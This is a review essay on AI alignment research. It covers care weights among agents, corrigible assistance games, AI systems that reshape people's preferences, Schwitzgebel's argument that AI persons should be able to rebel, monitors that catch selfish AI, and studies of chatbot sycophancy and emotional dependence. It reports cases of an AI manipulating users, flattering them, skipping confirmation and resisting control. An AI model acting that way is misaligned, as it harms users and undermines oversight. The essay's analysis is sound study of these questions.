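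The agents' estimates of the future helped only when agents could see the whole map. When each agent could see only its surroundings, the estimates became misleading and cooperation among inequity-averse agents collapsed. Benevolent agents still coped well if they used their estimates to decide which actions to reinforce rather than adding them to the reward.

The method works best when all the agents like the same things, which is its main limitation. In one test, two of the five agents in Cleanup valued apples twice as much as the others did. The group still divided the apples about evenly, but so did agents that knew the true rewards, so this test couldn't show how much harm wrong guesses about rewards do.

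### Fixed care, conditional care and payment

Agents can also cooperate by rewarding each other. *Learning to Incentivize Other Learning Agents* (Yang, Li et al., 2020) introduced agents that can add to another agent's reward when it does something useful. Simply giving agents an action for rewarding others didn't work reliably, because a reward changes the recipient's behaviour only after the recipient has learned from it, often many episodes later. The paper's agents instead calculate how a reward will change what the recipient learns, and how that will affect their own future rewards, minus a penalty for giving rewards. In Cleanup, one of two such agents cleaned full-time while the other collected almost all the apples and rewarded it. Their total reward came close to that of centrally controlled agents, which suggests that an unequal division of labour can work very well if the cleaner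 is rewarded.

The main ways of caring or cooperating lead to different results in the prisoner's dilemma. With b at 3 and c at 1, the payoffs per round after learning should be roughly as follows:

| Agent | With its own kind | With a selfish learner |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed w above ¼ | 2 each | Agent −1, partner 3 |
| Inequity-averse, β above ¼ | 2 each, or stuck at 0 | 0 each |
| Bayesian Reciprocator | 2 each | 0 each, after some early losses |
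| Pays for cooperation | 2 each | Agent just under 2, partner just over 0 |

The last result assumes that the agent giving rewards defects and gives its partner barely more than the 1 the partner loses by cooperating. Yang and colleagues found much the same pattern when they paired a reward-giving agent with an ordinary learner. The learner cooperated to get the rewards while the reward-giving agent defected.

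Whether this is exploitation depends on what the payment is. If it is money, the partner gains slightly and can stop when the payments stop, so the deal is unequal but not ruinous. But if the payment is only a number added to the partner's training signal, the partner loses 1 every round while its signal goes up, just like the agent with a w of 1. Yang's agents can't refuse a payment, and the researchers leave open how to prevent agents from misusing this power. They suggest that a more intelligent agent might judge how the payer behaves before deciding whether to accept.

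Conditional care can also depend on the agent's own actions. Mehta and Shah (2026), in *Calibrating Artificial Guilt*, penalised an agent only when its own risky choice left its partner with less than expected. They set the size of the penalty from 40 people's reports of how happy they felt in a similar task. The agents chose the safe option in 46 per cent of rounds, and people chose it in 48 per cent. But the match may be due to chance, because the human data were too noisy to rule out a penalty of zero and the researchers trained each version only once.

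One advantage of a fixed weight, which the table doesn't show, is that the agent would keep helping someone who can never return the favour, such as a patient too ill to do anything for anyone, even when helping reduces its own reward. The Bayesian Reciprocator has no reason to do this because it stops helping partners who give nothing back, and neither does a paying agent, because it pays only for what benefits itself. A designer could limit the fixed-weight agent's sacrifice, without making its help depend on getting something back, by keeping w well below 1 and capping how much the agent may give up for any one partner.

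## An AI that takes human reward as its objective

Most of the agents in Cleanup and Harvest received one another's rewards as exact numbers. An AI that works for a person doesn't receive the person's reward as a number, so it has to infer what the person wants from what they say and do. The standard model for this is the assistance game, which Hadfield-Menell and colleagues called cooperative inverse reinforcement learning in 2016. The AI has a w of 1, because the person's reward is its only objective, but it starts out unsure what that reward is.

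### Asking before acting

Lazarski and Fisac (2026), in *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, describe a version in which the two take turns. The person knows the goal, written θ, while the AI has only a probability for each goal the person might have. The person acts first. The AI sees the action, revises its probabilities and then acts itself. Their two actions together change the world, and both players receive the same reward,

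R(s, a_H, a_R; θ)

where s is the state of the world and a_H and a_R are the person's and the AI's actions. The AI doesn't know θ, so it chooses the action with the highest expected reward, averaged over the goals it still thinks possible.

Suppose Sam's AI assistant finds a cheap flight that he couldn't cancel. He would either be glad of it, which is worth 10 to him, or regret it, which is worth −10. Answering a question first costs him 1 in annoyance, but lets him turn the flight down. The assistant's expected scores are:

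| Chance that Sam wants the flight | Book at once | Ask first |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 2 | 5 |
| 90% | 8 | 8 |
| 95% | 9 | 8.5 |

Sam knows something the assistant doesn't, so it asks him whenever it estimates more than a one in ten chance that he doesn't want the flight. The same reasoning applies to an off switch. If Sam reaches for the switch, he has probably noticed that the assistant is about to do something bad for him, so an assistant whose only objective is his good has a reason to let him press it. *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable Under Capability Asymmetry* (Mohseni, 2026) quotes the computer scientist Stuart Russell, who concludes that such a machine "will defer to human control actions".

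But the assistant stops asking once it is confident enough, or if it thinks Sam is a poor judge of what he wants. If he gives the wrong answer 40 per cent of the time, asking is worth only 1 in the first row, so the assistant does better to book the flight without asking.

An AI can also be confident and wrong. Lazarski and Fisac's robot helps a person build one of two shapes out of four blocks. Two blocks are already stacked and the person adds the third. If she wants an L, a block on top and a block at the side are equally useful, but if she wants the other shape, only a block at the side is. An ordinary robot assumes that she places whatever block helps, without thinking about what the robot will learn from it. When she puts a block at the side, the robot changes its probability for the other shape from b to

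2b / (1 + b)

With b at 0.3, this is only 0.46, so the robot still assigns an L the higher probability and finishes one. Putting the block on top would have been worse for her, since that placement fits only an L. A robot that starts more than two-thirds sure that she wants an L will therefore build one whatever she does, even though its only objective is to give her the shape she wants.

Lazarski and Fisac's remedy is a robot that assumes the person chooses her moves partly to inform it. Putting the block on top would have shown clearly that she wanted an L, so when she puts it at the side, the robot infers that she wants the other shape. They prove that in a certain class of games, the person can then correct the robot whatever it believed at first. So an AI has to be good at understanding corrections as well as willing to accept them.

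Real people have far more than two possible goals. *AssistanceZero* (2025) scaled the method up to about 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals, where most earlier studies had ten or fewer. Handling more possible goals doesn't help, though, if the person has no settled goal to discover. *The Specification Trap* (2025) distinguishes uncertainty about which utility function a person has from uncertainty about whether they have one. If Sam has no way to compare his loyalty to his sister with his own ambitions, more questions won't bring the AI closer to an answer.

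The problem gets worse when an AI can do things people have never imagined. Conitzer illustrates this in *What Would It Look Like to Align Humans with Ants?* with humans who serve ants. A council tries to determine what the ants would want if they understood what humans understand. It decides that some ants would like to travel at nearly the speed of light and watch other colonies develop faster. The council members are uncertain about the ants' preferences and eager to learn them, as an assistance game requires, but the ants may have no preferences about such things.

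### Making people easier to please

Assistance games usually treat a person's goal as fixed. Actual people change their minds, and an AI that they talk to every day can influence how. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, therefore let the AI's actions change the person's reward function along with the world. In their model

T(s′, θ′ | s, θ, a)

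is the probability that action a turns state s and person θ into s′ and θ′. Here θ stands for everything that affects how the person evaluates events, including beliefs and moods. Two versions of one person can score the same event differently, so a designer has to decide which version does the scoring.

In one of their examples, Alice asks her AI assistant to help her eat healthily and to refuse any later requests for junk food. The assistant has learned to maximise her future satisfaction, so it soothes her worries about her health, which works better than continually encouraging her to eat well. She goes on eating badly, but without the guilt. She ends up truly satisfied, although this outcome would have horrified her when she made the request. Asking her permission wouldn't prevent this if the assistant asked only after it had changed her mind.

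Another example has numbers. Bob doesn't want to see conspiracy theories, and scores each one at −100. Once he has seen one, he becomes a conspiracy theorist and scores the next at +100. If the AI does nothing, it scores 0 with the original Bob. Suppose it shows him conspiracy theories for ten steps:

| Who scores the ten steps | Total |
|---|---|
| Bob as he was at the start | −1,000 |
| Bob as he is at each step | −100 + 9 × 100 = 800 |
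| Bob as he is at the end | 1,000 |

An AI that adds up Bob's score at each step will convert him if it plans at least three steps ahead. One that maximises his final judgment will convert him even if it plans only one step ahead, because he is glad afterwards.

Carroll and colleagues prove a general version for cases in which the AI can make one irreversible change to a person. If the AI maximises the sum of its rewards at each moment and plans far enough ahead, it will make the change whenever the changed person can give it a higher average reward per step than the unchanged person ever could. The loss from making the change occurs once, while the gain recurs at every later step, so a gain of 1 per step will eventually outweigh a loss of 50. The superintelligence in Byrnes's *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives*, which brainwashes people into admiring it, is an extreme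 case.

Planning over a shorter period removes some of these incentives but leaves others. A system that considers only the next click will choose clickbait, even though people soon learn to distrust its recommendations. YouTube explored longer-term planning partly to avoid this.

We can't tell from the numbers alone whether an influence is bad. If we replace the conspiracy theories with exercise, which Bob dreads until he has tried it, the table stays the same but many people would want the AI to persist.

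### Which version of a person should count?

Carroll and colleagues compare eight possible objectives, and find a flaw in each:

| Whose judgment the AI maximises | What can go wrong |
|---|---|
| The person's at each moment | It changes the person when later rewards repay the cost |
| The person's at the end | Earlier objections count for nothing |
| The person's at the start | It holds the person to old wishes |
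| What the person's would have been without the AI | It can't help the person's values improve beyond that |
| The person's at each moment, with any influence forbidden | It may be able to do almost nothing |
| The person's now, looking one step ahead | It may choose clickbait, and it can't plan |
| That of one version the designer prefers | The designer may choose badly |
| Every version's, acting only if none would rather it did nothing | It may be able to do nothing at all |

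Recommendation systems that learn from clicks are closest to the first row. Standard chatbot training, which uses people's comparisons of finished answers, is closest to the second or sixth, depending on how one describes it. Carroll and colleagues think this training may explain some flattery, because the model can earn a good rating by persuading the rater.

Relying on a person's original wishes can lead to unwelcome influence, even though it seems the safest choice. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man named Derek wants above all to be a poet, even if it wouldn't make him happy. An AI that maximises his original wishes persuades him to become one. He hates the life and scores every day of it at −10, but the AI keeps encouraging him because the earlier Derek would have approved. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) raises a related problem for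 whole societies, in which an AI that holds people to their past preferences suits them less and less as circumstances change.

The last row is Carroll and colleagues' own proposal, which is the most cautious. It works when all versions of a person agree, for example that they should learn to read. In Bob's case, it only allows the AI to do nothing. Carroll and colleagues conclude that designers will have to choose between doing very little and taking a position on which influences are acceptable. They are still cautiously optimistic, because people regularly help friends whose wishes change without a theory of how to do it.

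Later work has mostly tried to limit influence rather than define the right kind. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) proposes measuring how far a person's preferences have shifted from what they would have been under some baseline, and limiting both the size and speed of the shift. This would prevent a sudden conversion like Bob's, but it would also limit a good teacher. An AI that changed people's preferences a little every year could still change them a lot unless the limit also covered the total. The baseline is also a problem, because nobody can observe what Alice would have wanted if she had never used her assistant.

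Companies also have their own reasons to influence people. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) warns of "preference laundering", in which a system gradually teaches its users to want what is commercially or politically valuable to someone else, and can then truthfully report that it gives them what they want.

### Would a devoted AI lack self-respect?

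An AI that lives entirely for others might also be wronged. In *Against Designing “Safe” and “Aligned” AI Persons (Even If They’re Happy)*, the philosopher Schwitzgebel (2025) discusses Klara, a robot in a novel by Kazuo Ishiguro who is perfectly content and wants nothing more than to serve the girl she belongs to. He thinks building her would be an atrocity, though a pleasant one, because her makers would have left her unable to value herself as other people's equal.

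He calls an AI safe if people can rely on it not to act against human interests, and aligned if its goals match theirs. He argues that safe and aligned AI lacks the capacity to reject its designers' values and rebel against oppression, and that anything with a human's moral standing should have this capacity. He concludes that nobody should make an AI with that standing safe and aligned. If someone objects that Klara could rebel but never would, he replaces the capacity with a tendency to question the values one was given and an inclination to resist oppression.

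To defend the importance of self-respect, Schwitzgebel imagines someone who sees a train full of passengers in a mirror, all of whom deserve respect, and then recognises one of them as himself. It would be strange for him to decide that this passenger alone doesn't deserve respect. Schwitzgebel thinks a soldier who dies to save a child may be admirable, but one who dies to spare a comrade a 5 per cent risk of death is making a mistake. That soldier acts as if the comrade's life were worth at least twenty times his own, and a fully aligned AI would have to do the same if people wanted it to.

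The argument applies only to AI that has a human's moral standing, perhaps because it is conscious and can suffer. It also assumes that such an AI has interests beyond the desires its designers gave it, since otherwise Klara would have no other interests to neglect. Schwitzgebel doesn't object to making an AI safe and aligned if it lacks that standing. But he doesn't expect anyone to be able to tell within the next twenty years which systems have it, and he would forbid designers to make an AI safe and aligned unless they know it lacks that standing.

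Some philosophers would accept Klara. A classical utilitarian, who counts only pleasure and suffering, has little reason to object to a world full of delighted servants, and Schwitzgebel admits that he and the utilitarian will probably disagree. Steve Petersen compares an AI servant to someone who freely chooses to wash dishes for a living. Schwitzgebel responds with the example of Cam, who has tidied the student cafeteria at his university since the 1980s and spends his weekends riding a motorcycle through the desert. Cam respects himself, but a robot like him would quit if the job got bad enough and wouldn't give up its motorcycle just because somebody wanted it, so it would be neither safe nor aligned in Schwitzgebel's sense.

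A better reply is that self-respect doesn't require a readiness to rebel by force. A conscientious objector may refuse an order, say publicly that it is wrong, and go to prison without fighting the guards, and we don't conclude that he lacks self-respect. An AI could likewise value itself, refuse to do wrong and argue for better treatment without ever using force or deception to avoid correction. Schwitzgebel would probably answer that anyone should fight back if treated badly enough. That is plausible between people, who have roughly equal power and can judge each other's motives fairly well. It is less plausible for a new kind of mind whose motives nobody can yet check and which might cause human extinction, a danger Schwitzgebel takes seriously. He would himself allow a safe and aligned AI person if that were the only way for humanity to survive.

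This reply justifies restraint only while the danger lasts, and it gives no reason to build an AI that can't value itself. It is therefore much less extreme than Max Harms's proposal, as Wilbin summarises it, to train an AI with deference to human control as its only objective and no moral values. Such an AI might refuse to help Sam hurt his sister, but only if the people in control wanted it to.

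### Giving people more options

An AI could try to increase people's ability to get whatever they want, instead of working out what that is. Researchers call this ability empowerment, and measure it by how much a person's choices determine what happens next. In the simplest case, where each choice reliably produces a different result, empowerment is the logarithm of the number of possible results. If Ruth has the ingredients for four dishes, her empowerment over dinner is log₂ 4, or 2 bits. If an AI buys enough ingredients for her to make any of sixteen dishes, her empowerment rises to 4 bits, and the AI doesn't need to know which dish she will choose.

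*Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (2025) applies the idea to a coding assistant. A language model estimates how predictable each possible continuation of the code is, and the assistant learns to write the longest one whose predictability stays above a threshold. It then stops, so the person doesn't have to write the routine code but still makes the important design decisions.

Empowerment is also mathematically linked to reward. *Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents* (2025) gives a result from Myers and colleagues that if rewards are uniformly distributed across states, an agent's empowerment sets a lower limit on its average reward. Roughly, someone who can reach many different states can probably reach some good ones. But actual wishes are far from uniform, and if Ruth only ever wants burgers, the twelve extra dishes don't help her.

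Empowerment can also hide dependence on the AI. Ruth has her 4 bits only while the AI keeps shopping. If it stops and she has forgotten how to shop, she may have fewer options than she started with. A designer would have to measure what she can do without the AI as well as with it.

Cannell (2022), in *Empowerment is (almost) All We Need*, argues that empowerment could account for much of what people value, apart from a few things such as sexual attraction and love. Byrnes (2026), in *Empowerment, corrigibility, etc. are simple abstractions (of a messed-up ontology)*, objects that an AI aiming to empower people could still change what they want. It could brainwash someone into wanting as many paperclips as possible, then make that person extremely good at producing them. The person would have plenty of power to get what they wanted, but most people would say that the AI had taken away their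 agency.

To exclude such cases, the AI has to distinguish manipulation from good advice. Byrnes thinks people do this by asking whose free will an action came from. If Sam tricks Ruth into pressing a button, we trace the action back to him. But Ruth's desires all have causes too, such as her upbringing or an empty stomach. The better an AI can predict how she will respond to each thing it might tell her, the less sense it makes to treat some of her decisions as starting with her.

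Byrnes considers several ways to repair the idea. One is to penalise an AI for making people's values different from what they would have been if it had done nothing, but even true information can change what someone wants. Another is an AI that doesn't care what people end up wanting. Byrnes doubts that it could explain anything difficult, because a good teacher has to care whether the student understands, and beliefs affect desires. An AI could also rely on people's own judgment of which influences are good, but then it might gradually change that judgment. People who are good at influencing others usually think of it as inspiration or leadership rather than manipulation, and an AI might do the same.

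One commenter replied that any capable mind must already solve a version of this problem, because it divides big tasks into smaller ones and must keep the part working on one subtask from taking over the other parts. The commenter inferred that there may be a natural form of non-manipulation for researchers to discover. Byrnes doubted that human minds have such separate parts. He thinks people keep the larger goal in the background while they work on a detail, and that an AI could do the same with its supervisor's wishes. He considers this the obvious default plan but doesn't claim to know how to make it work.

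Byrnes's objection seems right about the definition of empowerment, but some cases are clear even without a sharp boundary. Developers can test whether an AI lies to people or hides facts they have asked for, without first defining manipulation in general. The difficult cases are those where an AI says nothing false but people's wishes slowly shift in a direction that suits it.

### How much care a powerful AI needs

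To avoid the problems of complete devotion, a designer might prefer an AI that has its own goal but also cares somewhat about people. In the prisoner's dilemma, a weight w of just over a quarter was enough for cooperation, but Mohseni's model suggests that a moderate weight would not be enough for an AI far more capable than people.

In the model, people get a share x of one unit of resources and the AI gets the rest. Once the AI no longer needs people for anything, its payoff is

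(1 − α) × κ(1 − x) + α × u(x)

where κ is its capability, or how much of its own goal it achieves per unit of resources, and u(x) is the human payoff. The weight α plays the part of w. In the worked examples

u(x) = 1 − e^(−sx)

where s is how productive resources are in human hands. Before AI, people had all the resources and s was 1, so their payoff was about 0.63. Suppose AI raises s to 3. People then need only a third of the resources to be as well off as before.

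Now let κ be 100. When people have a third, another hundredth of the resources is worth 1 to the AI's own goal and about 0.011 to people. With α at 0.9, the AI counts these as 0.1 and 0.01, so it would rather take the resources for itself. If people have no power to hold out for more, the AI leaves them the following:

| α | Share left to people | Human payoff (0.63 before AI) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0 | 0 |
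| 0.98 | 0.13 | 0.32 |
| 0.99 | 0.36 | 0.66 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.95 |

An AI that puts nine-tenths of its weight on people leaves them nothing, because it can do so much more with the resources for its own goal. With all the bargaining power on its side, the α that it needs to keep people as well off as before is

α* = κ / (κ + u′(x_h))

where x_h is the share people need, here a third, and u′(x_h) is the rate at which they gain from a little more. In this example the rate is 3/e, or about 1.10:

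| Capability κ | α needed | The same as a care weight, α/(1 − α) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.48 | 0.9 |
| 10 | 0.90 | 9 |
| 100 | 0.989 | 91 |
| 1,000 | 0.9989 | 906 |

Mohseni also proves a lower limit that holds for any way of bargaining. This limit approaches 1 too, and is 0.981 at κ = 100. The units we use to measure the two payoffs affect any particular value of α, but not the approach to 1.

The result depends on the AI's goals being insatiable, meaning that as the AI grows more capable, extra resources become ever more valuable to it relative to their value to people. Making paperclips without limit would be such a goal. If the AI could get enough of what it wanted, or if s grew as fast as κ, a smaller α would do. With s equal to κ, the required α stays at about 0.73. Mohseni also assumes that AI will become independent of people, which the model doesn't show. While the AI still needs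 human labour or institutions, it has a reason to pay for them even with α at 0. The number of horses and mules in the United States fell by more than half once tractors and motor vehicles replaced them, which shows what can happen when that need ends. If an AI could get what it wanted without taking anything people have, they would keep their old standard of living even if it didn't care about them.

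If people value being able to correct an AI, as well as the resources they get from it, the AI has to care about them enough to accept correction, even if its own goal is modest. The α needed for this doesn't grow with the AI's capability, but it grows with how well correction works, because more effective correction gives the AI more to lose.

Competition between AI systems could also reduce the care that designers build in. In Mohseni's model, an AI that leaves people a third of its resources grows more slowly than one that leaves them nothing. If monitors catch the selfish version half the time and take half its resources, it loses a quarter on average, which is less than the third the other version gives up, so the selfish version spreads. Lo and Zhao (2026) are slightly more hopeful in *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI*. If people are more willing to restore failed AI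 systems that have helped them, selection can favour some helpfulness. But it may favour too little for people to survive, and the advantage of helping can disappear once AI systems can restore themselves.

The AI in the example keeps 64 per cent of the resources and spends them on its own goal, so it isn't selfless, even though an α of 0.99 looks very close to codependency. Its weight on people has to be large because it is so capable of pursuing that goal. A large weight doesn't by itself remove the AI's grounds for refusing a request, since a designer could give people's long-term welfare a very high weight and still have the AI refuse what someone asks for today.

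The high weight is more dangerous if the AI can change what people want, which Mohseni's basic model leaves out. An AI with α at 0.99 would gain by teaching people to be as happy with a tenth of the resources as they were with a third, because it could use the difference for its own goal. A high weight on the wrong measure also protects people less than it seems to. Suppose α is 0.99, but only half of the AI's concern for people is for their actual payoff. The other half is for a measure such as reported satisfaction, which the AI can maximise without using any resources. Mohseni's formula then gives an effective α of 0.98, and people end up with about half of what they had before AI.

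## Chatbots and the people who come to depend on them

Developers already train chatbots partly on how satisfied people say they are. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that ChatGPT first learns from examples of good answers, then writes its own. The training program scores these on several reward signals, including whether they are correct, helpful and safe, and whether users like them. The model's behaviour depends on which signals the developers include and how much weight they give each one.

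Suppose Sam has quarrelled with Ruth and asks a chatbot who was right. A frank answer scores 8 for quality and 5 for how much Sam likes it, while a flattering answer scores 6 and 9. If the reward is the quality score plus w times the liking score, the frank answer gets 8 + 5w and the flattering one gets 6 + 9w. Training then favours flattery when w is above ½, even if nobody at the company wants it.

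### The update that OpenAI withdrew

In April 2025 OpenAI changed this balance by accident. An update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with changes to memory and other features. OpenAI believes these changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

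The update had done well in OpenAI's standard tests, and the small number of users who tried it liked it. The user trial was unlikely to reveal the model's sycophancy, because it measured much the same approval that had helped to cause it. Some expert testers thought the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and released the update anyway. It finished the release on Friday 25 April, changed the model's instructions on Sunday night to reduce the flattery, and began restoring the previous version on Monday.

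In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, its first statement on the withdrawal, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give more weight to long-term satisfaction. This should help if users come to regret the flattery, but not if they come to like it. *GPT 4o sycophancy post mortem* quotes Ryan Lowe, formerly of OpenAI, who considers it risky to train on thumbs-up data at all. The data are still useful, since a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. OpenAI also changed several things at once, so its account doesn't establish how much of the flattery came from the ratings.

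### Flattery and quarrels

Flattering answers can also affect people outside the conversation, such as Ruth. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, found that 11 leading models endorsed users' actions 49 per cent more often than people did. The researchers also gave the models 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a dispute and ask whether they were in the wrong. The models sided with the poster 51 per cent of the time, although the forum had judged every poster to be in the wrong.

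The team then ran three experiments in which some participants got answers that supported them in a quarrel and others got answers that criticised them. Compared with those who got criticism, the people who got support changed as follows:

| Experiment | Participants | Belief that they were right | Willingness to make amends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined quarrel, with a warm or a neutral tone | 804 | +62% | −28% |
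| Imagined quarrel, with the answer labelled as human or AI | 801 | +43% | −21% |
| Their own past quarrel, in a live chat | 800 | +25% | −10% |

Neither the tone nor the label significantly affected these results. When participants wrote to the other person in the quarrel, 75 per cent of those who had read criticism apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50 per cent of those who had read support. The supportive answers were less likely to mention the other person's point of view.

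People still rated the supportive answers as better, trusted the model more and were about 13 per cent more willing to use it again. Many called it "objective" or "fair" when it had only repeated their own view. Training the model on these ratings would make it more likely to leave quarrels unresolved.

The experiments had no neutral group, because people tended to read neutral answers as support. Some of the difference may therefore come from criticism making people more apologetic, rather than from flattery making them less so. Some participants in the live chats may also have been right about their quarrel, and it's not clear that those people should have apologised. The experiments measured what people intended after a single conversation, so we don't know how many friendships suffered.

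### Does using a chatbot make people lonelier?

To find out whether chatbots affect people's social lives, researchers need to follow users for longer and compare them with people who don't use chatbots. Guingrich and Graziano (2025) did both in *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*. They randomly assigned 183 people to spend at least ten minutes a day for 21 days either chatting with Replika, a popular companion chatbot, or playing word games. Among the 155 who finished, the two groups did not differ significantly in loneliness, in a broader measure of social health, or in how they thought the activity had affected their relationships. A trial of this size could easily miss a small effect, but the result is evidence against a large one.

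The Replika users reported a stronger desire for company and support after one week (1.95 against 1.46 on a five-point scale) and after two, but not at the end. Those who wanted more company at the start tended to see Replika as more humanlike, and people who saw it that way reported larger effects on their relationships, mostly good ones. Guingrich and Graziano propose that this is how chatbots influence people's social lives. But seeing Replika as humanlike was not significantly linked to the separate measure of social health. Word-game players who attributed more of a mind to the games also reported larger effects on their relationships, so part of the pattern may come from how some people answer questionnaires.

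A larger trial by MIT and OpenAI compared different ways of using ChatGPT but had no comparison group of people who didn't use it. Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use*, assigned 981 people to use text, a neutral voice or an engaging voice for four weeks, and to have personal, non-personal or open-ended conversations. None of these conditions significantly affected loneliness, contact with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot or problematic use. But people who chose to use the chatbot more had consistently worse outcomes, whichever condition they were in.

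The researchers did not assign how much people used the chatbot beyond what the trial required, so the link with heavy use doesn't establish that heavy use harmed them. Someone having a bad month might feel lonelier and also talk to ChatGPT more. Fang and colleagues also found more dependence among people who trusted the chatbot and felt socially attracted to it, and here too the cause could run in either direction.

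Surveying the same people over a year gives some idea of whether loneliness or chatbot use comes first. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Chatbots Are Like Potato Chips*, the psychologists Elizabeth Dunn and Dunigan Folk surveyed about 2,000 adults in the United States, Britain, Canada and Australia four times. Their paper, *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?*, reports that when people used chatbots more for company, they later felt more emotionally isolated, as measured by a single question. On a broader and more stable measure, feeling less connected predicted more chatbot use, but chatbot use didn't significantly predict feeling less connected. Loneliness and chatbot use may therefore each increase the other, though the paper warns against strong conclusions because the analysis was exploratory.

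A chatbot may also do less good than the company it replaces. beSpacific's *Texting a Random Stranger Better for Loneliness Than Talking to a Chatbot* describes a study by Ruo-Ning Li and colleagues, in which 296 new university students spent two weeks texting a supportive chatbot, texting a randomly chosen fellow student or writing a short journal. Texting the chatbot did not bring the same psychological benefits as texting a fellow student. The difference matters most for people who could have talked to somebody else, which is often not possible at three in the morning.

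Yuan, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Mental Health Impacts of AI Companions*, interviewed 15 people who used companion chatbots and found that the chatbots gave them emotional support and a safe place to practise talking to others, though some worried about relying on them too much. They also compared Replika users' Reddit posts from the year before and the year after they joined Replika forums with posts by similar people who didn't use it. The Replika users came to write more about other people, but also expressed more loneliness and more suicidal thoughts. The comparison adjusts for many differences between the groups, but it can't rule out that people turned to Replika because their lives were getting worse.

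### A model that seeks a relationship

The most informative trial varied the chatbot's behaviour. Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, had 2,026 British adults talk to a language model for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. They controlled how strongly the model sought a relationship by adding a fixed pattern of numbers to its internal activity. Multiplying the pattern by −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 or 1 gave five versions. The coldest was formal and avoided closeness, while the warmest joked, expressed emotions, talked about its supposed experiences and showed a personal interest in the user.

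The main comparison pools the two warm versions and the two cold ones. It leaves out the version at 0, whose manner changed easily when a user asked. On scales of 0 to 100, the warm versions scored higher on most measures:

| Measure | Warm versions compared with cold |
|---|---|
| How likeable people found the model | +7.4 |
| How helpful they found it | No significant difference |
| Sadness when conversations ended | +6.0 |
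| Feeling connected and understood | +10.3 |
| Relying on it between sessions | +2.7 |
| Wanting AI companionship in future | +5.8 |

Liking, attachment and the wish for future AI companionship all peaked at a warmth setting of 0.5 and were lower at 1, perhaps because a machine that claimed to have lived a life put people off. The researchers estimated that the median model released in 2025 was as warm as a setting of about 0.27. A developer who made it somewhat warmer would move it towards the level at which people became most attached.

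None of this improved people's wellbeing. After a month, the warm and cold groups differed by only 0.02 standard deviations in emotional health and 0.05 in social health, and both differences could easily be due to chance. The warm versions did put people in a slightly better mood right after a conversation, but this benefit shrank over the weeks.

Separately, the researchers assigned people to talk about either personal matters or British politics. The personal group ended with slightly worse emotional health than the politics group, but no worse than people in a parallel study who had only one conversation all month. So the personal conversations may have failed to help rather than done harm, although the researchers did not assign people at random between the two studies.

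People's enjoyment of the warm versions also faded. They rated the warm versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones after the first conversation, but only 4 points more after the twentieth. They also felt less and less understood. Their sadness at the end of conversations rose by about 2 points a week on average, and faster with the warmer versions. Kirk and colleagues interpret this as wanting something more while liking it less, a separation that Berridge's group also found in rats. They classified 23 per cent of participants as showing this pattern, and estimated that it would appear in one extra person for every 20 who used a warm version instead of a cold one.

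The evidence that attachment deepened is weaker than it appears from these figures. Sadness rose mostly in the last week of the trial, perhaps partly because people were about to lose the model. Sadness at parting is also an imperfect measure of wanting, because people can be sad that something is ending without wanting more of it. At the end, people could spend extra time saying goodbye to the model, and 44 per cent did, compared with 28 per cent in the study with a single conversation. This at least measures behaviour rather than opinion, but many people also said goodbye to the coldest version, perhaps to see how it would respond.

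### Whom people turn to next

Many people who get emotional support from a chatbot didn't set out to find it there. Shi, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Stumbling Into AI Emotional Dependence*, give the example of someone who asks for help with a tense email, complains about a colleague while explaining it, and gets a sympathetic reply. They compare this to making friends at work. The next time something goes wrong, the person remembers the sympathetic reply and that the chatbot was available.

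They support this with another result from the trial of 981 people. At the start and end, participants said whether they would prefer to discuss personal issues with a person or an AI. Their answers changed according to what they had been talking about:

| Assigned conversations | Preference for people | Preference for AI |
|---|---|---|
| Personal | −10.3% | +11.6% |
| Open-ended | −5.4% | +9.5% |
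| Non-personal | Little change | Little change |

The researchers assigned the topics at random, so this is better evidence of cause and effect than the link between heavy use and loneliness. It also fits the British trial, in which people who talked about personal matters came to want more AI companionship. But these are stated preferences, and in the same trial the assigned topic had no significant effect on how much people socialised. Some of the change may be reasonable. Someone who learns that a chatbot is good at discussing personal problems has a reason to use it again, just as they would have a reason to go back to a helpful friend.

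Shi and colleagues worry about what happens if the change continues for years. People deepen their friendships partly by asking each other for support, so someone who asks a chatbot instead may have fewer close friends to ask later. A four-week trial can't test this, and is also poorly suited to detecting rare but severe harm. Adam Raine, a 16-year-old, died by suicide after months of conversations with ChatGPT. His family testified to the US Senate, and Shi and colleagues describe how the chatbot had come to present itself as his closest confidant.

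They propose that chatbots should tell people when a conversation has turned from a task to emotional support, and should encourage them to talk to a friend or a professional as well. They would also forbid companies from rewarding chatbots for keeping people online through emotional conversations. The last proposal seems the most useful, because a company that profits from long conversations has little reason to make its reminders effective.

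### When a relationship changes its own judge

Suppose Sam at first thinks a friend should sometimes tell him he is wrong. After a year with a chatbot that never does, he finds Ruth's objections tiring and gives the chatbot the highest rating. His rating is sincere, but using the chatbot has helped change the standard he judges it by.

Kirk, Gabriel and colleagues argue in *Why human-AI relationships need socioaffective alignment* (2025) that close relationships with AI undermine the usual way of aligning it. Developers decide what people want, train a model to provide it, and ask people whether it has succeeded. This assumes that what people want exists independently of the model. But a close relationship can change both what users want and how they judge what they get, so the developers' goal changes as they train the model to meet it. The same problem arises in formal models of an AI whose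 objective is human reward, but Kirk and colleagues add that people are especially open to influence from someone they feel close to.

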